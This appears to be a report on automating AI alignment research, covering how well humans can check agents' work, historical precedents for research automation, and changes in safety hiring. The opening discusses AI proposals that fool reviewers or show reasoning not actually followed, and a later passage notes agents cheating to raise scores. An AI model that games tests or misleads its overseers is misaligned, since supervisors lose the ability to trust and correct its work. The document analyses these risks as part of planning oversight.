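The formula assumes that a supervisor who spends long enough on a piece of research can tell whether it is right. Critics doubt that this holds for alignment. *Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* argues that companies that leave alignment to AI are "admitting defeat", because they don't expect to solve the problem themselves. They would be relying on an untried technique for a problem of unknown difficulty. This raises the question of whether people who couldn't find a solution would recognise one.

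The usual reply is that checking is easier than solving. Many people can follow a mathematical proof they could not have found themselves. In 2022, Leike wrote that he found it much easier to judge whether an alignment idea was promising than to come up with one.

In the discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment*, one commenter objected that searching for proposals that look good to reviewers also selects for proposals that fool them. Another commenter imagined 2^200 proposals that look promising, of which only 2^100 would work, so one picked at random would almost certainly fail.

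A third commenter replied that the same counting argument applies to proposals by people. If so, almost everything people write to look like good alignment work would be persuasive but bad, which the commenter considered only partly true. Human researchers don't pick proposals at random. The critic answered that people can examine the reasoning behind their own proposals and explain it to others, while an AI system might present reasoning it hadn't followed.

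Even if checking is easier than solving, it may not be reliable enough. Suppose one proposal in 1,000 would work, and reviewers accept 90% of the good ones and 1% of the bad ones. Out of 100,000 proposals, they accept 90 good ones and 999 bad ones, so only 8% of the accepted proposals would work. To raise this to 90%, they would have to accept only one in every 10,000 bad proposals. Rejecting good proposals does much less harm, because agents can write more.

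Leike made this last point in the same discussion. He thought it unlikely that people could reliably reject every bad proposal, and defended the weaker claim that people with AI assistance are better at evaluating proposals than at generating them. AI could help supervisors find flaws they would otherwise miss, but they would then depend on it for part of their judgment.

One commenter guessed that designing AES, a widely used encryption standard, took perhaps a tenth of the effort that had gone into learning how to recognise a good cipher. Researchers first had to discover the kinds of attack a cipher must withstand. If alignment is similar, people who work on what a solution must withstand are needed well before agents start proposing solutions. These people may also have to be about as skilled as those who could solve the problem, in which case automation wouldn't reduce the need for top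 researchers.

Pfau argues that supervisors cannot check every judgment and leave only the routine work to agents, because agents make small judgments throughout a project, such as what to plot or which pattern to mention. Leike replies that most of these judgments matter little, and he expects people to keep evaluating the important results for some time. Checking only those results would take less time, but someone would have to identify them without relying on the agents' own account.

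An experiment could settle part of this dispute. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* describes a proposal to give safety researchers faulty research or a faulty model and see whether they notice the flaws without being told about them. If they missed fairly simple flaws, they would be unlikely to find subtle ones. The proposal's author now thinks that it mostly doesn't work in its original form, but that a similar test might. In the closest attempt so far, several teams examined a model that researchers had tampered with. A test that used agents' research instead would show how long a careful check takes and how many flaws it misses. A company needs both figures to decide how many supervisors to hire.

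## What did earlier research tools do to scientific jobs?

Nobody yet knows how many people automated alignment research will need, but machines have taken over large parts of scientists' work before. In some cases an occupation disappeared within a generation, while in others the same people kept doing much the same research with a better tool.

### Human computers

Until the middle of the twentieth century, a "computer" was usually a person who did calculations for a living. The Mathematical Tables Project, which the US government set up in New York in 1938 to give work to the unemployed, had about 450 computers at its peak. A small group of mathematicians under Gertrude Blanch did the work of research leads, planning each calculation and breaking it into steps. The computers, who needed little mathematical education, did the work of implementers by carrying out those steps.

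Electronic machines then took over the arithmetic. A person with a desk calculator needed about 20 hours to work out the path of an artillery shell. ENIAC, completed for the US Army in 1945, needed about 30 seconds. Demand for calculation grew vastly over the following decades, but human computers still lost their jobs because machines could do all of the arithmetic.

Electronic computers created work for people who could program them. Planning a new problem for ENIAC took weeks, and setting its switches and cables took days. Its first six programmers were women who had been calculating artillery shell trajectories by hand. At the Langley aeronautics laboratory in Virginia, Dorothy Vaughan, who ran a unit of human computers, learned the programming language FORTRAN and taught it to her staff. By 1980, a few hundred thousand Americans worked as programmers, most of them outside science.

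The change took about twenty years. As late as 1962, the astronaut John Glenn wanted Katherine Johnson, a mathematician at Langley, to check the electronic computer's figures for his orbit by hand before he flew. There seem to be no good counts of how many human computers became programmers and how many left. Historians have written much more about those who succeeded, so the move to programming was probably harder than the famous cases suggest.

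### DNA sequencing

In the early 1980s, a technician sequenced DNA by pouring a gel, running samples through it and reading the pattern of bands by eye. Machines began to do the reading in the late 1980s, and those introduced in the mid-2000s could sequence huge numbers of fragments at once. The cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $100 million in 2001 to little more than $1,000 by the end of 2015.

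Biologists responded by sequencing almost everything. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) reports that public databases now hold hundreds of millions of protein sequences. Storing, cleaning and interpreting this data grew into a profession of its own, bioinformatics. Bench technicians did not necessarily move into the new jobs, since skill with gels is little help with statistics. Nobody seems to have counted how many retrained.

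Cheap sequencing also created a backlog of work for structural biologists. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and biologists can read their order from DNA. To understand how the protein works, they also need to know the shape into which the chain folds. Finding that shape by experiment could take months or years and cost around $100,000, so the backlog grew as sequencing improved. Fewer than 0.1% of known proteins had a structure determined by experiment.

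### AlphaFold and the structural biologists

AlphaFold2, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. At a competition in 2020, its predictions were nearly as accurate as experiments. DeepMind put 365,000 predicted shapes online for free in July 2021, and a year later it had posted more than 200 million. Anyone could now look up the kind of result that structural biologists had trained for years to get by experiment.

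Hill and Stein found no drop in experimental work after AlphaFold's release in July 2021. They counted 61,638 protein structures that researchers submitted to the field's main database between 2017 and early 2024, excluding duplicates and structures from the Covid-19 virus. Submissions continued at the same rate after the release, or perhaps slightly faster. By the end of the period, more than 60% of new structures used data collected after the release, so researchers weren't just finishing old projects. Leading journals also kept publishing experimental structures at a similar rate.

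One explanation is that a prediction can't replace everything an experiment provides. AlphaFold usually predicts a protein's default shape, whereas a biologist may need the shape it takes when a particular drug attaches to it. In a comparison of about 100 structures that Hill and Stein cite, AlphaFold also misplaced roughly 10% of the amino acids whose positions it had predicted with very high confidence.

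AlphaFold also speeds up only part of an experiment. In X-ray crystallography, the most common method of finding a protein's shape, researchers grow crystals of the protein, fire X-rays at them and work out the shape from the resulting pattern. The last step is easier if they can start from the known shape of a similar protein. When there isn't one, they can now start from AlphaFold's prediction. By early 2024, more than half of the structures of this kind with a reported starting model began from an AlphaFold prediction, though researchers still had to grow the crystals.

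Hill and Stein counted structures and papers, not people, so their results don't show that structural biologists' jobs were safe. If AlphaFold made each structure quicker to solve, a smaller workforce could have produced the same number. Hill and Stein also point out that many of these scientists have tenure and may prefer to continue the work they trained for, even if it is no longer worth the cost.

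Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, compared individual researchers and found that those who built on AlphaFold submitted experimental structures at a 45–49% higher rate. If a quarter of the field had raised its output by 47% and everyone else's had stayed the same, total submissions would have grown by about 12%, but the total was flat. Part of the difference may therefore reflect who chose to use AlphaFold. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched researchers on their earlier records, but matching can't remove every difference in talent or funding, and another study that Hill and Stein cite found that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt the tool.

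The clearest gains went to biologists who use protein structures but don't determine them. Research on proteins that had no known structure before AlphaFold rose by 15–40% relative to research on proteins that had one. Kellogg Insight's *What Happens When AI Transforms a Specialized Field Overnight?* (2026) describes a laboratory that studied fertilisation in zebrafish but couldn't determine protein structures itself. With a predicted structure, it could form and test a hypothesis instead of waiting for somebody else to solve the structure.

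Early drug research on the newly predicted proteins didn't increase, at least up to 2024. Hill told Kellogg Insight that drug discovery has so many bottlenecks that automating any single task would hardly change its pace. Safety research could hit a similar bottleneck if agents produced hundreds of methods for reducing deception and nobody could tell which were safe to use in a commercial model.

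### Robots and routine work

Laboratory robots were supposed to free scientists from routine tasks. For *The digitalisation paradox of everyday scientific labour* (2023), Ribeiro, Meckin and colleagues observed and interviewed synthetic biologists, who redesign living things and often use robots to do it. They also ran a survey.

Automation had made the scientists' work more complex and added to the variety of routine tasks. Ribeiro and colleagues describe tasks such as checking data, sharing it, putting it into standard formats and looking after the robots. They call this effect the digitalisation paradox. For example, a scientist might keep track of 20 hand-tested samples in a notebook, but when a robot tests 2,000, somebody has to label them all, make sure the files match the labels and find out why one plate gave strange results.

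Ribeiro writes in *When AI complicates our work instead of simplifying it*, an article for a general audience, that many workers may find the new tasks mundane. So automation can preserve jobs without making them more interesting. Safety researchers who spend the day restarting agents and reading their logs may recognise this. But Ribeiro and colleagues studied how scientists spent their time, so their results can't show whether a laboratory with robots needs more scientists or fewer.

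Agents might also do the new routine work themselves. Unlike a pipetting robot, an agent can reformat its own data and often repair its own script, so such tasks are a less dependable source of work for people than they were in synthetic biology.

### A cheap sensor

In November 2010, Microsoft launched the Kinect, a motion-sensing camera for its Xbox games console, at about $150. Within days, hackers had found out how to connect it to an ordinary computer, which made motion sensing far cheaper for researchers.

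Teodoridis (2018), in *Understanding Team Knowledge Production*, used the hack as a natural experiment because it lowered costs for reasons unrelated to the researchers. The cheaper technology partly replaced motion-sensing specialists, whom teams would previously have wanted as members, and made it easier for specialists from other areas to take part.

The tool was therefore a substitute for one kind of expert and a multiplier for others. Coding agents could have a similar effect on safety research. A psychologist who studies lying might once have needed a machine learning engineer to run an experiment on deceptive reports, but may now be able to run a simple one with an agent. However, Teodoridis studied the composition of teams, and a motion-sensing specialist whom one team no longer needed may have found plenty of work elsewhere.

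### Teams that use AI have fewer beginners

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) covers the whole of natural science instead of a single tool. The researchers used a language model, which they trained for the task, to find the papers that used AI among 41.3 million from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. It found about 311,000, or 0.75%.

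Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, received almost five times as many citations, and worked in smaller teams.

| Average number per paper | Teams not using AI | Teams using AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior scientists (had not yet led a project) | 2.89 | 1.99 | −31% |
| Established scientists | 4.01 | 3.58 | −11% |
| Whole team | 6.90 | 5.57 | −19% |

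Junior scientists account for about two-thirds of the difference in team size. The pattern is similar to the one in the team of leads and implementers, but much milder than in the 40-hour project, where agents cut the implementers' hours by almost 88%. Most of the AI in these papers was far less capable than an agent. The most common methods included support vector machines and principal component analysis, which find patterns in data but can't write a program or plan a study.

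Smaller teams don't necessarily mean fewer jobs for junior researchers. If a group publishes three times as many papers with two juniors on each instead of three, it has twice as many places for junior authors, although the same few people may fill them. Juniors who used AI had a 14% higher chance of going on to lead a project than other juniors, and they got there in an expected 7.3 years instead of 8.7.

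Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect. Ambitious scientists may be quicker to adopt AI, and a project that suits AI may need fewer people for other reasons. A study of existing data, for instance, needs nobody to run the laboratory. The results held when they compared scientists with similar early careers, which makes it less likely that ambition alone explains them.

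They also measured the range of topics by mapping each paper to a point in an abstract space, with papers on similar subjects close together. Papers that used AI covered a range about 5% narrower. The most likely reason is that AI needs data, so scientists who use it choose topics where data is plentiful. AlphaFold seems to have had the opposite effect. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026) also treat its release as a natural experiment in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, and argue that AI can redirect a field's attention to new areas. The findings are compatible because AlphaFold supplied information about proteins for which there had been little. In safety research, agents work best on problems with a benchmark, so they could draw the field towards those problems unless somebody builds benchmarks for the neglected ones.

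### A study that nobody should use

In November 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers of MIT posted a paper about a company that gave its materials scientists an AI tool. The paper reported that the tool took over much of the work of generating ideas and that scientists with good judgment gained the most. Many people quoted it because it seemed to settle what AI does to research jobs.

In May 2025, MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) announced that an internal review had concluded the paper should be withdrawn from public discourse. Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025), which had mentioned the study, now carries a note quoting MIT's statement that it has "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". People still cite the paper in arguments about AI and research, but it is not evidence for any view, including that good judgment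 will become more valuable.

### Programmers and mathematicians today

Some scientists say AI is already replacing junior staff. A report in *Nature*, summarised in *AI is threatening science jobs. Which ones are most at risk*, identifies routine coding, data analysis and basic computational work as the most vulnerable. Students, postdocs and other junior researchers have traditionally done this work. Xuanhe Zhao, a mechanical engineer at MIT, said some basic roles in computer modelling were already becoming obsolete because "AI is doing this much better than entry-level scientists". Senior project leaders and people who do experiments by hand seemed safer.

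Such statements show what employers think, but they aren't counts of jobs. Research software engineers, who write programs for scientists, disagreed about AI tools at a 2025 workshop. The Software Sustainability Institute's *Is AI After My Job?* reports that in many teams some members embraced the tools while others kept their distance, and that relatively few engineers had fully adopted advanced coding assistants. Agents have improved a great deal since then.

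Mathematicians now face a larger change, because AI can do what many of them consider the core of their work. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs from nearly 60 institutions between 17 September and 8 October 2026. Of these, 69.9% said the chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) adds that 76.3% expected more difficulty getting an academic post. Nearly everyone had answered before OpenAI released hundreds of further results on 6 October.

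The survey measures expectations, and Brandenberger and colleagues say it isn't rigorous. They distributed it through departments, group chats and word of mouth, so people with strong feelings about AI were probably more likely to reply. The question about staying in mathematics also didn't mention AI, so the answers may reflect other worries. For example, *Before the Exodus?* reports on 916 young biomedical scientists surveyed shortly after the US government began to change science funding in early 2025. The share who thought they would probably stay in academia had dropped by 22 percentage points in six months because of the policy changes.

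Respondents' comments are more informative about how jobs might disappear. One imagined a university administrator choosing between $2,000 of AI use for a professor and $40,000 a year for a postdoc. Choosing the AI would be a mistake if the postdoc did things that AI couldn't, but the administrator might not know that. Another found it equally plausible that demand for mathematicians would rise, because keeping up with AI may take more of them, or fall, because AI can do most of their work. A third thought the human role was shifting from solving problems to explaining the solutions.

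Some of those jobs may also go unfilled because people no longer want them. One respondent might leave because they find working mainly through AI less enjoyable, even if it produces good mathematics. Another was thinking of moving into AI safety, so disruption in other fields could increase the supply of safety researchers.

A reporter for Understanding AI spoke to more than 20 mathematicians in Philadelphia in the summer of 2026 and was surprised to find many of them optimistic (*Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*). They included prominent professors, who have less to fear from a shrinking job market than students do.

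### Why the outcomes differed

Growing demand protects jobs only while people still do part of the work, as weavers did in the cotton mills. Demand for arithmetic grew far more than demand for cloth, but human computers still lost their jobs because machines took over all of the calculation.

| Case | What machines took over | New or remaining scarce work | Effect on workers | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
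| Human computers | All the arithmetic | Programming | Occupation disappeared; some became programmers | About 20 years |
| DNA sequencing | Most of the bench work | Interpreting the data | Bioinformatics grew; nobody seems to have counted the technicians | 20 to 30 years |
| AlphaFold | Predicting shapes | Experiments on what predictions leave out | Experimental output steady; headcount unknown | No fall in output within three years |
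| Laboratory robots | Handling samples | Looking after data and robots | More varied routine tasks; headcount unknown | Not measured |

The effect on workers also depended on whether they could do the work that remained. ENIAC's programmers already understood the calculations, so they had to learn the machine but not the mathematics. A sequencing technician had to learn statistics and programming, which is closer to starting a new career. An engineer who writes experiments for safety research would probably find it easier to switch to checking them than to choosing problems, because the engineer already knows how experiments go wrong.

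The long transitions also helped, because over twenty years an occupation can shrink largely as people retire and employers hire fewer beginners. Agents have changed safety research much faster. In early 2025, METR found that AI slowed experienced developers down, and by August 2026 agents could search for remedies to alignment failures on their own. A student who began a five-year doctorate in 2024 will graduate into a different job market.

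### Tools that couldn't design an experiment

All these comparisons have a serious weakness, because the earlier tools didn't decide what work to do. ENIAC carried out calculations that people had planned, and a sequencing machine didn't choose which organism to sequence. AlphaFold can't judge whether a protein on a zebrafish egg is worth studying. In Anthropic's August experiment, by contrast, agents proposed methods, tested them and chose what to try next.

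The new work that earlier tools created went to people because the tools couldn't do it. Human computers could become programmers because ENIAC couldn't write its own programs. Today, an engineer who loses coding work to agents and moves into data analysis or experimental design will find agents doing that work too. The new scarce work has to be something agents do badly, and what they do badly may change again before people finish retraining.

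Researchers could also trust the older tools more than they can yet trust agents. AlphaFold gives a confidence score with each prediction, and biologists can test a prediction by experiment. AlphaFold can't detect the test and change its answer. Agents sometimes cheat to raise their scores, so people have more checking to do than they would expect from any of the historical cases.

Mathematics is probably the closest comparison, since AI there produces ideas and carries them out. But mathematicians may lose more of their work than safety researchers do, because a proof checker can confirm most of what AI produces in mathematics. The number of jobs that mathematics departments advertise over the next two or three years will be better evidence than what happened to human computers.

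## How is automation changing whom safety organisations hire?

Agents change how much an employer gains from each of a candidate's skills. In the 40-hour project, an average researcher spends 20 hours on execution and 20 on judgment and checking. Agents cut the execution time to 2.5 hours. Suppose three other candidates each differ from that researcher in one respect.

| Candidate | Hours per project without agents | Output relative to average | Hours per project with agents | Output relative to average |
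|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average researcher | 40 | 1.00 | 22.5 | 1.00 |
| Twice as fast at execution | 30 | 1.33 | 21.3 | 1.06 |
| Twice as fast at judgment and checking | 30 | 1.33 | 12.5 | 1.80 |
| Four times as slow at execution | 100 | 0.40 | 30 | 0.75 |

The two fast candidates are equally valuable without agents, but with them fast execution adds only 6% and fast judgment adds 80%. The slow coder, whom few employers would have considered before, now does three-quarters of an average researcher's work. Good judgment depends more on which experiments people choose than on how quickly they choose them, so these figures show only the direction of the change. If automation is already affecting recruitment, employers should be giving less weight to coding and more to judgment.

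### What employers expect

In late 2025, MATS Research, which pairs aspiring safety researchers with experienced mentors, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed. The interviewees said that senior engineers use agents far better than junior ones. Experienced engineers notice when an agent's code is badly designed and tell it what to fix, while junior engineers often accept code that somebody later has to rewrite. The organisations expected to need fewer juniors for execution within two to five years, and more people with research taste who can direct agents.

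Around January 2026, most safety organisations still wanted what MATS calls "iterators", researchers who develop an existing line of work by running experiments. MATS's co-executive director, Ryan Kidd, explained why this was starting to change in a podcast interview from that time, The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. He said that coding agents lower the technical skill people need to contribute. He also expected agents to take over more of the experiments, which would make managing people and agents the harder part of the work.

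Kidd therefore thought that "amplifiers", such as research managers, would probably be the most in demand within a year or two, as they already were at organisations with 10 to 30 staff. But most of the technical organisations MATS interviewed expected "connectors", who start new lines of research, to become more valuable within two years. Employers thus seem to agree that running experiments will matter less, but disagree about what will become more important.

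John Teichman, who conducted the interviews, had not formally checked how well similar forecasts from 2024 had held up. Kidd also made his forecast conditional on AI progress, which he thought might be slower. Progress was not slower, and by August 2026 agents could propose, run and compare experiments on their own, so demand for junior execution may fall sooner than the estimated two to five years.

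### What vacancies show

AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) covers 69 jobs that eight safety organisations were advertising on 17 June 2026. Only 6% were open to people early in their careers. The paper counted a job as early-career if its title included a word such as "intern" or "junior", or if its description called for at most two years' experience. Another 46% had senior titles, and most of the rest gave no indication of seniority. Eleven of the jobs listed a minimum amount of experience, and the median minimum was four years.

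Six per cent of 69 is about four jobs, so two more junior vacancies would have raised the share to more than 8%. The senior titles include chief of staff and director, jobs that have little to do with writing experiment code. The count also leaves out organisations without a public feed of vacancies, and posts that employers fill through people they know.

The count covers a single day, so it can't show that automation has changed hiring. Safety organisations already preferred experienced recruits because they had few people to supervise beginners, and that alone could produce the same mix of vacancies. Agents may strengthen this preference, since a busy lead can now give a small task to an agent instead of a beginner. Measuring that effect would require counts from the same organisations before and after agents became useful.

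Anthropic has published workforce figures over time for the whole company, but not for its safety teams. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that hiring managers increasingly emphasised autonomy and judgment over technical expertise and implementation. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) quotes their figures for technical departments, where juniors had fallen since early 2025 from 27% to 9% of new hires and from 21% to 14% of staff.

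The number of juniors may have grown even though their share fell. The company tripled in size, and if its technical departments did too, the number of juniors in them doubled, for example from 21 of 100 people (21%) to 42 of 300 (14%). The number of juniors hired each year would have fallen unless technical hiring also tripled.

Managers' own explanations are better evidence that AI played a part. In an internal Anthropic survey in April 2026, about a third of machine learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers reported hiring fewer people because of AI, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a similar reason for recruiting more people with long experience, saying that "the returns on intuition are much greater than before", as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*.

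Anthropic sells the agents that its managers credit with changing whom it hires. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) notes that researchers interviewed by the Guardian questioned the study's motives and framing, because the company may soon list on the stock market. Anthropic is also much better known than it was in early 2025, so it may simply find experienced people easier to attract.

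Individual advertisements show less change. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety's (CAIS) *Senior Research Engineer* (2026) is for someone who can take projects "from premise to publication" with fairly little guidance. But CAIS has also advertised for a research engineer to run experiments and build tools for training and evaluating models, and Redwood Research wants experience in machine learning and software engineering for its technical roles. Employers who expect coding to matter less still ask for it, perhaps because people who can't code find it hard to tell when an agent's code is wrong.

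### Junior workers in other fields

There is much more data on the wider labour market. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used American payroll records to compare occupations by how many of their tasks AI could affect. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by 10% in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

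Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, but not in those where people mainly use it as an aid. These two kinds of occupation differ in a way that resembles the difference between an implementer's job and a research lead's.

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, compared firms instead of occupations. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its operations, and found 10,433 adopters among about 281,000 American firms. In their May 2026 update, junior employment at adopters fell about 9% relative to other firms over the six quarters from the start of 2023, while senior employment continued on its earlier path. Adopters also removed tasks that AI can do from their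 junior job advertisements.

Hosseini and Lichtinger also compared juniors with seniors at the same firm, so a shock that affected both groups equally can't explain the fall in junior employment. But the fall began within months of ChatGPT's release, when AI could replace few employees. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms cut hiring because they expected automation. If so, the fall may be temporary if those expectations were too high.

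The main objection is that jobs exposed to AI began to deteriorate months before ChatGPT's release. In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) found that the risk of unemployment in these occupations began to rise in early 2022 and then levelled off. After they accounted for exposed occupations' stronger response to interest rates, AI exposure after ChatGPT explained almost nothing more. They also found that graduates from 2021 onwards entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier graduates, a gap that also opened before ChatGPT.

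Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that, among young workers, the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 18 percentage points behind the least exposed fifth, whether or not they controlled for interest rates. Controlling for the share of workers with degrees reduced the gap to 9 points. Either something other than AI has hurt graduate jobs, or AI has hurt them because graduates do the kind of work it can do. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and don't claim to have shown that AI caused the fall.

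Frank and colleagues have the stronger case about 2022, but their unemployment records end in October 2025 and their data on new jobs end in December 2024. The gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues measure grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, long after interest rates had peaked, so AI is a plausible cause of at least its recent growth.

Safety research involves a lot of the coding that AI automates, so its junior jobs are probably exposed too. But the field is growing, by roughly 25% a year according to an estimate Kidd cites. If beginners' share of new hires fell by 20% while total hiring grew by 25%, organisations would hire as many beginners as before.

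### People with ideas who can't code

With agents, safety organisations can also hire people with good ideas whom they used to turn away for coding too slowly. Experiments on individual tasks support this. Hosseini and Lichtinger cite several in which generative AI helped less experienced workers most. But they found little sign that firms adopting AI had moved senior tasks into junior jobs, at least up to early 2025.

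The slow coder could have the same trouble as the junior engineers in MATS's interviews. If finding mistakes in an agent's code takes ten extra hours per project, each project takes 40 hours and the coder's output falls from 75% to 56% of an average researcher's. An organisation could limit the loss by having one experienced engineer review code for several people, if that engineer has time.

Kidd adds that young people may have an advantage because they have used the newest tools constantly. About 20% of MATS fellows have no bachelor's degree, and about 15% have a doctorate. About half of Anthropic's technical staff arrived without machine learning experience, according to its recruitment page *Shape how AI meets the world*. These figures show that an unusual background doesn't rule people out, but they don't show that agents are the reason.

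Small teams gain as well. A study that needs 2,000 hours of execution and 500 hours of judgment and checking would take two researchers more than eight months if each had 1,800 hours a year for projects. If agents made execution eight times faster, it would take them two and a half months, so the pair could attempt a study they would previously have left to a larger group.

### Defining the roles

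A hiring manager can start by finding where work is held up. If agents' results go unread, the organisation needs someone to check them and build better tests. If agents are idle because nobody has a good question for them, it needs a research lead. If its research leads spend most of the week managing people, it needs a research manager. "Research engineer" could describe any of these jobs, so an advertisement should name the decisions the person will make, such as whether a result is sound enough to act on.

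AI companies also need engineers to build safety methods into commercial models. MATS Research found that this work usually requires years of industry experience, because a change that reduces harmful answers must not make the model worse at coding or following instructions. Companies fill many of these posts with their existing engineers. Someone with good ideas but little coding experience would be a poor choice, even with help from AI agents.

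### Testing judgment and checking

Coding tests reveal less about candidates when an agent can pass them. Kidd reported that some companies now let candidates use AI in coding interviews, as they would at work. MATS still used coding tests that detect AI use, but was considering tests that allow it, which are harder to design and mark. People applying to work with Neel Nanda, who studies the internal computations of AI models, spend ten hours investigating something they find interesting, with AI if they wish, and present the results.

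A polished result from such a task may reflect the agent's skill more than the candidate's. The employer can learn more by reading the log and asking why the candidate abandoned one approach or trusted a surprising number. Every candidate should also get the same agent and budget, or the test will partly measure who can afford a better model.

To test how well candidates check an agent's work, an employer could give them its code, logs and report with several planted flaws. One flaw isn't enough, because someone who normally catches half of such flaws has an even chance of catching it. If candidates must catch at least seven of ten flaws, and their chances of catching each one are independent, that person passes 17% of the time, while someone who normally catches 80% passes 88% of the time. Some of the material should be sound, so that candidates can't do well by objecting to everything.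 The flaws should also include a doubtful definition or comparison, since an agent could probably find a bug in a script.

Research judgment is harder to mark. If a test asks candidates to choose between two proposed projects, one senior researcher's preference is an unreliable standard, because experienced researchers often disagreed in the study by Baig, Joren and Benton. It would be better to have several people mark each candidate's reasons, and to see whether candidates change course when new results undermine their plan.

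Some of MATS's interviewees wanted four-week work trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people. Others found even three-month projects too short to tell independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision. AI agents may make four-week trials more informative, because a candidate who can run the first experiments within days has most of the month left to interpret the results and decide what to do next.

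Employers in the interviews also wanted mentors to write standard evaluations of candidates' research taste, speed of execution, communication and independence. Speed of execution now depends largely on the AI agent a candidate uses, so it would be more useful to record how often the candidate caught the agent's mistakes before the mentor did.

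## Train safety researchers now, or wait for automated labour?

Someone who starts training as a safety researcher today will apply for jobs after AI agents have improved further. Whether the training is worthwhile depends on how long it takes, when agents take over the execution of research, and how much people can still contribute after that.

Suppose a person trains for *L* years and then adds one unit of useful research a year. Agents take over execution at time *T*, and from then on the person adds *k* units a year. This continues until a horizon *H*, when people can no longer contribute or others have already made the decisions that the research could have influenced. If the training ends before *T*, the person's total contribution is

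(*T* − *L*) + *k*(*H* − *T*).

With one year of training, a takeover after 2.5 years and a horizon of five years, this comes to 1.5 + 2.5*k*. The total is 1.5 if people become redundant (*k* = 0), 4 if their value stays the same (*k* = 1) and 6.5 if it doubles (*k* = 2). With five years of training, the total is zero whatever *k* is, because training takes up the whole horizon.

| Agents take over execution after | Total if *k* = 0 | Total if *k* = 1 | Total if *k* = 2 |
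|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| 2.5 years | 1.5 | 4 | 6.5 |
| 4 years | 3 | 4 | 5 |

In these cases, moving the takeover from one year to four changes the total by at most 3 units, while raising *k* from 0 to 2 adds 2 to 8 units. When *k* is 1, the date of the takeover makes no difference. Forecasters publish many estimates of *T*, but there seem to be none of *k*.

One reason may be that *k* differs so much between people. It is close to zero for someone who can only write experiment code, and probably above 1 for someone who can build a test that is hard for agents to cheat. So *k* depends partly on what people learn while they train.

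### When agents might take over execution

The closest published forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a group that models AI progress. It predicts when a leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead gave separate medians of January 2030, November 2027 and January 2029. From December 2026, that puts *T* about one to three years away. The uncertainty is much wider than the spread between these medians, since Lifland's 80% range runs from June 2027 to October 2070.

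One of their methods extrapolates the speedup that engineers get from AI. Kokotajlo put the speedup at 2 times, assumed that the part above 1 doubles every five months, and guessed that engineers become dispensable at 20 times. The part above 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so engineers would become dispensable in May 2028. If each doubling took ten months instead, the date would be early 2030.

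These forecasts also change quickly. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first three months of the year. Under the earlier forecast, someone starting a three-year course in January 2026 could have expected to finish before agents took over coding. By August, his median was more than a year before the end of the course.

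In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted in November that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies chose to slow down. They mean AI that a company would prefer, on its own, to a team of the world's best researchers without AI. That wouldn't make *k* zero, because AI and people together might still do better than AI alone. But they also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, which could put *H* barely a year away.

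The main reason for the change was METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Company leaders expect progress to be almost as fast. Lermen (2026) cites OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who expects a fully automated research system by 2028, and Anthropic's Jack Clark, who sees a 60% chance of AI research without any human involvement by the end of 2028.

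Other experts expect a much longer wait. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, if it arrives this century. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, said 2047. The definition requires AI to outperform most professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost, so agents could take over experiment code long before then.

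Recent experience favours the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, while company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. This record is a good reason to plan for AI to take over execution within one to three years, but it doesn't show that 2050 is wrong, and the horizon could be anywhere from about one year to several decades.

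### Saving money for cheaper agents

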